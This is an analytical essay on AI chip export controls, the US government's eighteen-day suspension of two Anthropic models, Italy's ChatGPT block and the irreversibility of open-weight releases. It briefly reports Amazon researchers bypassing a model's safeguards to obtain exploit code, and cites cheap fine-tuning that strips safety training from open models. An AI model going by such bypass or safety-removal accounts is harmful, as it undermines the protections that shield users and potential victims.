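The US government has changed its policy on AI chips more often than on any AI law, and officials have justified almost every change by the race with China. The chips are processors that perform the vast number of multiplications needed to train and run a model. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who abroad may have them. It can rewrite its rules without a vote in Congress, as with encryption in the 1990s.

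### A speed limit with a gap in it

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best data-centre chips, the A100 and H100, to China. General rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

The rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling the A800 and H800 in China, which calculated quickly but had slower connections. Supporters of the controls thought the rules had mistakenly allowed too much, and BIS corrected this in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on "performance density", which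 relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries.

Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new limits, the H20. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, had said of any chip redesigned this way, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her department did not restrict the H20 during the rest of her term. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and additional chipmaking machinery. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, wrote that these rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

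### A rule for the whole world

Chinese companies could still rent time in other countries on chips they were not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of several American cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that this equalled Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

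The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, limited most other countries to about 50,000 each until 2027, and blocked almost all sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Poland and other countries in the middle group objected to their status. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

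If the Diffusion Rule was too restrictive, correcting it was easy and took four months. BIS later wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. But the Commerce Department had no replacement ready, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. Chinese companies could therefore go on renting US AI chips abroad.

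### The H20 and the H200

The H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H100 at calculation, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export it. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unneeded stock and orders. That May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure and claimed that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

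The administration gave way in July and granted the first licences in August. Officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue in return, but never put this in a regulation. Complaints then came from the other side, as a group of security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the reversal a "strategic misstep".

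In December 2025 Trump promised to allow sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, and BIS formalized the change in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

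By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deliveries in late August. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason, although American policy still allowed the sales.

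### Licences for rented chips

The rule of 19 November 2026 extended the controls to rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or some twenty other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and then supplying it to a Chinese customer.

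In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. The bureau had advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it, which Congress never passed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade such rentals. A company that relied on the old advice may therefore have been breaking the law for years, though a court could still reject BIS's interpretation.

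The turns so far compare as follows:

| Decision | Began | What changed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 left uncontrolled | October 2022 | Wider limits | 12 months |
| Chips as fast as the H200 barred from China | October 2022 | Case-by-case licences | 39 months |
| Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Announced withdrawal | 4 months |
| H20 blocked | April 2025 | Licences granted | 4 months |
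| Renting left open after the Diffusion Rule | May 2025 | Licences required | 18 months |

These times are short compared with those for satellites or reactors, but US officials learned little from them. Four months without H20s was too short to show how Chinese developers would manage without them. Some reversals had little to do with the merits of the rule, since a control that officials can trade away is easy to reverse whether or not it was a mistake. In September 2025, for example, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it, then suspended the change about six weeks later after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

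### What a new policy cannot undo

Chinese companies bought H800s during the year when the rules allowed it, and BIS could not take the chips back. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The effect of such a sale fades over several years as newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive. But anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as R1 permanently, and developers elsewhere learn from it long after the chips used to train it have been scrapped.

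A government can stop the rental of AI chips more easily than it can undo their sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if the owner starts using them to serve restricted customers. Operators who already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. By Collingridge's test, a government that wants to supply Chinese companies with computing power but might regret it should let them rent chips rather than buy them. It can end a rental in months, although it can't recall a model that the customer has already trained.

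A restriction is hard to undo because Beijing also has to agree. When Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and officials discouraged firms from buying it. Nvidia had sold China $4.6 billion of data-centre chips in the quarter before the block took effect. By late 2025, its sales under the new H20 licences came to only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

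In September 2025, Chinese antitrust officials reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them weaker chips to comply with American law. Later that year, the Chinese government reportedly told state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips.

The H200 did little better. The Reuters story *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, published by Republic World, reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $25,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to only about 100,000 chips, so Nvidia can't yet have counted most of the 600,000 as sold.

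Satellite makers had a similar problem when their European customers stayed with their new suppliers after repeal. Chinese companies, by contrast, still want the American product but are held back by their government. Beijing could release the chips from Hong Kong with one decision, but it would find it much harder to abandon factories it has paid for or software that programmers have rewritten for Chinese processors.

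### Nvidia's sales in China

In the year to January 2022, the last before the controls, Nvidia sold about $7.1 billion of products in China, or 26% of its revenue. That figure is based on billing address. Later figures, from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and its quarterly report, are based on where the customer has its headquarters, so the comparison is rough.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
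|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% |

Nvidia's sales to China doubled in the year to January 2025 despite the controls of 2022 and 2023, though Chinese customers got weaker chips for their money. Sales fell steeply after the H20 block, and in the quarter to April 2026 Nvidia sold China no data-centre chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200. The table also overstates how much computing power Chinese developers lost, because a chip that a Malaysian company buys and rents to ByteDance counts as a Malaysian sale.

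Estimates of what this cost Nvidia differ. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year if he could offer competitive products. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that after the November rule, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the next year. It also reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not reduce revenue because other customers were waiting for every chip. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, twice that of a year earlier, which so far supports Kress's view.

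Unlike Nvidia, Loral had no queue of other buyers when it lost a satellite order. Nvidia is worried about later years. It told investors that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build up the customers and programmers they need to "challenge us worldwide". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it would also be the first to notice if competitors were gaining ground.

### How good the Chinese chips are

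Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. According to its specifications, a 910C calculates about four-fifths as fast as an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would therefore have provided more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned for 2026.

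In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 had about 5% of the total computing power of those Nvidia produced. He expected this to fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips faster. McGuire wants to keep the controls, and his forecast relies on guesses about Huawei's factories. Some of Huawei's chips were made outside China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which obtained them through intermediaries.

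A chip's rated speed is also a poor guide to whether thousands of chips can work together for weeks without failing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling to supply enough capacity for training by late 2026. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether their systems could sustain long runs.

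### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters say the controls preserved a lead that American developers can use to be more cautious. Some of the best evidence comes from their Chinese competitors. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

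*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters story, carried by The Business Times, cites unnamed people close to two companies. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

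Z.ai was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. So the rule could have caused only the further delay from the end of the year into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

The American lead is about six months by most estimates, so a six-month delay for every Chinese developer would roughly double it. But the lead depends on the least affected Chinese company. Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek keeps to its schedule, the American lead may hardly change.

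The record before November is harder to interpret. After four years of controls, Chinese models were close behind American ones. They might have been level or ahead without the controls, though critics take the small gap as proof that the controls failed. Enforcement was also poor. A study described in The Indian Express found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If so, the record is better evidence of the effects of smuggling and renting chips than of what tight controls would do. Extra time also makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety, and Qian's conversations in Washington gave her reason to doubt that they would.

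### Whether they created a rival

Opponents say the controls hastened the rise of a rival that needs nothing from the United States. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 gave it another reason to build one. The later controls added customers for Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot, which had preferred to rent foreign computing power, now plans to ask those chipmakers about training on their processors.

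Huawei's chip sales are limited mainly by how many chips it can produce. If it can sell all of them even when competing with Nvidia, keeping Nvidia out of China will not increase Huawei's output this year. It may increase output considerably in later years, by making investors more confident and giving programmers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips.

Both claims can therefore be true at different times. Suppose that China could import 70 units of computing power a year and make 30 itself. With imports, its own output grows by 30% a year. Under a complete ban, it grows by 50%. After t years its annual supply is

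with imports: 70 + 30 × 1.3^t

under the ban: 30 × 1.5^t

| Year | With imports | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 121 | 68 |
| 4 | 156 | 152 |
| 6 | 215 | 342 |

With these invented numbers, the ban reduces China's annual chip supply for about four years, after which China gets more chips each year than it would have under free trade. Because chips last for years, its accumulated supply doesn't overtake the free-trade total until year 7. Both dates would be later if China's imports would have grown under free trade, and China would never overtake on either measure if the ban did not speed up Chinese production at all. People who agree on these effects could reasonably support the ban if they expect AI to reach a decisive level within three years, or oppose it if they expect that to take fifteen.

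Much of the evidence fits both claims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term while China becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, which gives each side some support. DeepSeek's efficient models could mean that its engineers became more efficient because chips were scarce, or that 2,048 legally bought chips were enough. Beijing's refusal of the H200s may reflect confidence in Huawei, but it also deprives Chinese developers of computing power when they are short of it, which is what the controls were meant to do.

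Chan's benchmark is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. A leading model trained that way in 2027 would strengthen the opponents' case considerably, though it would not prove that the controls were the cause. Continued failures would suggest that the controls will work for several more years.

Congress may settle the policy before that evidence is available. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, and that one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, with no end date. A law would stop a president from giving up the controls after a summit or a lobbying campaign, but it would also take the decision from BIS, which can change a rule in months. Congress used a defence bill to tighten the satellite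 controls in 1998, and loosening them took almost sixteen years.

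## Blocking hosted models and releasing open ones

The Commerce Department takes months to change a rule on chips, but in June 2026 it restricted two AI models and lifted the restrictions within eighteen days. It could act that fast because the models were hosted, meaning they ran only on computers their developer controlled and users reached them over the internet. A developer can switch a hosted model off and later back on. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it.

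### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault in the service exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The authority complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it (announcement reprinted in VareseNews, 2023). It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages (Garante, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024).

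The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot there without processing what users typed, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2023) reports that the company itself blocked Italian users.

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April to get the block suspended. It had to explain publicly how it used people's data for training, let them object, and correct or delete false statements about them. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose between their consent and its own "legitimate interest". It also had to ask users their age before letting them in. The other two measures were an information campaign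 in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan, due by 31 May, for checking ages properly.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after Italians lost it. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people throughout the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training. The block therefore benefited other Europeans, who never lost the service. OpenAI had not made these changes in the four months between ChatGPT's launch and the block, but the authority might have got them by setting a deadline and leaving ChatGPT running.

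The legal dispute lasted much longer than the block. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violating the GDPR and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. A Rome court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's privacy authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then, but the court held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

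Italy reversed its original block in a month, but the court case that ended almost three years later did not establish whether the block had been a mistake. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules (PPC Land, 2026).

### What Italian programmers did without it

The block gave economists a natural experiment, since Italians lost ChatGPT overnight while their neighbours kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' output with the change elsewhere:

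effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), published within weeks of Italy's block on ChatGPT, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other countries. It subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected them all at once, such as a holiday. It found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, and that searches for ways around the block rose sharply.

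A year later, with a larger sample of more than 36,000 users, they got different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, who did only slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose.

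Output on GitHub varies so much that a two-day change is hard to measure. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same block, reports weekly averages of 5.92 contributions for Italian programmers and 5.38 for French and Portuguese ones. The standard deviations, which measure how widely individual weeks differ from the average, were almost three times the averages.

Kreitmeir and Raschky studied a sudden restriction with a clear end date and a comparison group, and their estimates still changed from a large loss to a small gain for some users. Regulators will rarely have evidence that good about a mistaken restriction. The results are also weak evidence about the effects of blocking a chatbot in 2026, because ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy lost access to it, and few companies had built their software around it.

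### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that use it to defend against cyberattacks. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the restriction also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

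The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. It had often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written by lawyers for Just Security, calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

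Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered nearly every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Both depend on treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export, but the user receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export law. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, such as those containing what someone needs to carry out a cyberattack.

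The department had weakened its own legal position thirteen months earlier, when Trump's officials rescinded Biden's Diffusion Rule. The rule had created a control category for the weights of advanced models, so rescinding it gave up a power that the officials later wanted.

### What the government feared

The government acted after Amazon, an Anthropic investor, reported that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, claimed that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

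Anthropic denied that the finding was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before release. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 technology professionals, many of them security experts, signed a letter asking the department to lift the control.

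Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. But outsiders can easily test the claim about other models, which makes it more credible. If it is correct, the block kept very little from attackers, because they could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 instead. The government may also have worried about who had access to Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

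### How the block ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it again. The more dangerous of the two models came back first because the government could approve its users by name. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

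*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to contribute to standards for later models. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

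The same lack of procedure made the control quick to impose and to lift. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A formal review might have shown before the block whether weaker models could do the same thing, but it would also have left Fable 5 available for longer if the danger had been real.

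### The voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that was supposed to handle such problems by agreement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

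BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted to cut the 90-day period in the May draft to 14 days. The executive order bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department still demanded a licence under export law, which left companies unsure which approach to expect.

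When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. TNW (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI planned to make the model generally available within weeks and wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI agreed to this request two weeks after Anthropic lost both its new models in one evening. The request was formally voluntary, but Anthropic's loss gave OpenAI good reason to agree. This matters for reversibility because an informal request leaves no rule for Congress to repeal or a court to strike down. If officials ask for too much, a developer's only recourse is to refuse and risk receiving a similar letter.

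### What the eighteen days left behind

Customers lost access for almost three weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every program that called the models and work out which foreign employees could reach them. The stricter classifier and Anthropic's promises to the government remained after the block ended. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington.

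The block probably delayed Anthropic's research only slightly, because the company could continue training its next model and the order exempted citizens and permanent residents. If losing the two models slowed its research by a sixth, which is only a guess, the 18-day block delayed it by 3 days.

Claims that the block drove foreign customers away are harder to assess. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the block damaged trust in a way that will be difficult to repair. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it promoted as available without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence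 contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models.

These announcements show that competitors saw a chance to advertise, but not that many customers moved. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before anyone received the letter, so at most the block affected when and how the company promoted it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. But this rise began long before June, and low prices could explain much of it.

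Foreign customers might still leave later. Alcatel adopted its policy of avoiding American satellite parts three years after the 1999 law took effect. But that law was still in force then, while the block on Fable 5 ended before most companies could have replaced the model. It would be better to compare how many foreign customers chose American models before and after June, accounting for the general trend in countries' use of AI. Until someone publishes such figures, the loss of trust is plausible but unproven.

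### Copies that nobody can recall

R Street, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips with serial numbers. Hosted models also have a chokepoint, because all requests pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic could block everyone there, but not sort people by nationality. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut everyone out.

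In January 2025 Italy's Garante issued an urgent order against the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, much like the one against ChatGPT, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the model behind the chatbot, so Italians could still download R1 and run it themselves, or use a copy hosted by another company. The order protected the privacy of people who would otherwise have sent their data to DeepSeek, but the model remained available in Italy.

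The weights of a model are a list of numbers in a file. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion of them. If each takes four bits, the file is about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the file and a government orders them to delete it. Anyone who keeps a copy can make more, so every copy has to be deleted. If each person independently obeys with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of that is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

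In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Someone posted them on a public forum about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the model kept circulating.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over its safeguards. Anthropic could train a new classifier and put it between Fable 5 and its users within two weeks. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out the classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat in this way for less than $200.

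A later rule can still make a published model harder to find and to use on a large scale. Kimi K3 fits on one disk, but holding its weights in memory to run it takes at least thirteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to run a model that large must rent chips from a company that a government can regulate.

| Target of a later rule | What the rule can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
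| Websites that distribute weights | Remove public copies | Private copies and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud companies and data centres | Stop them from hosting the model or serving certain customers | Owners of enough chips, and models small enough for a home computer |
| Businesses that use the model | Impose safety duties and fines | People who hide what they do |
| The developer | Set conditions for its next release | Developers in other countries |

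Small models are the hardest to control. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using open image generators on their own computers to make images of child sexual abuse. The EU's new ban can stop companies from selling or hosting such systems without safeguards, and police can prosecute people who make the images, but neither removes the programs from offenders' computers.

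How long a mistaken release matters depends on the kind of harm. If a model is dangerous because it attacks software better than defenders can protect it, the danger fades as defenders get better models and fix the flaws. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, a copy may be just as dangerous in ten years, because people's immune systems do not improve the way software does. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so that short lag is reassuring about risks like software attacks but not at all about risks like biological weapons.

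### The American decision to monitor

In his 2023 executive order, Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration answered in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government leave developers free to publish weights while it collected and evaluated evidence about the risks and prepared to act.

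This policy resembles Collingridge's advice to detect errors early, but it does not meet his other condition, that people can easily undo the damage. Once monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, a restriction can only affect later models. The policy works if danger rises gradually, so that each model causes limited harm and people learn from that harm how dangerous the next may be, but it fails if a catastrophic model follows harmless ones.

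The Trump administration has been more enthusiastic about openness. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on them instead of Chinese ones. The June 2026 order bars using its section on frontier models to require permission for the "publication" of new ones. Export law also exempts software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review notes. A company that publishes its weights can therefore escape the kind of control that disabled Fable 5, which makes open release the legally safest option even though nobody can correct it afterwards.

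### China considers licences for weights

China has gained more from openness than any other country. Its companies won users around the world by giving away models that Americans mostly kept closed. But on 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI to the list of technologies that need permission for export. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

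1. Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or frequency of use.

The computing threshold would have no immediate effect. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Only four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the size threshold, though several companies were close. The ranking test would affect far more developers, because organisations publish different rankings and the draft does not say which ones count. The draft also covers technology that open-weight developers usually keep private, such as their training methods.

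It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website would count as an export. The ministries collected comments on the draft for a month but made companies register certain technology transfers immediately. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. If so, Beijing could approve each release separately. It might allow most of them, since openness has brought Chinese companies customers and prestige, but block a model it considered too useful to foreign militaries or hackers.

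The ministries said the draft would not apply to technology that is already public, so they accepted that published weights cannot be recalled. But this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule takes effect. A long consultation usually helps officials avoid restricting too much, as it did with China's chatbot rules in 2023, but in this case it could encourage the irreversible releases that the rule is meant to control.

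### Openness as a danger and as insurance

People who want to restrict open weights rely mainly on option value. A developer can start with a hosted model and publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They recommended giving researchers controlled access and widening it as evidence accumulates, which would keep some of the benefits of openness.

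Suppose that publishing a model brings 10 more units of benefit a year than hosting it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, that publishing a dangerous model causes 200 units of harm, and that a year of hosting would reveal the danger before it harmed anyone. Compared with hosting the model for two years, publishing it at once is worth 2 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 0. Hosting it for a year and then publishing it only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

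The answer changes if someone else has already published an equally dangerous model. Attackers will then do the same harm whatever the developer decides, so publishing at once is worth 20 more than hosting, and waiting only wastes time. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues likewise argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that regulators should consider marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it.

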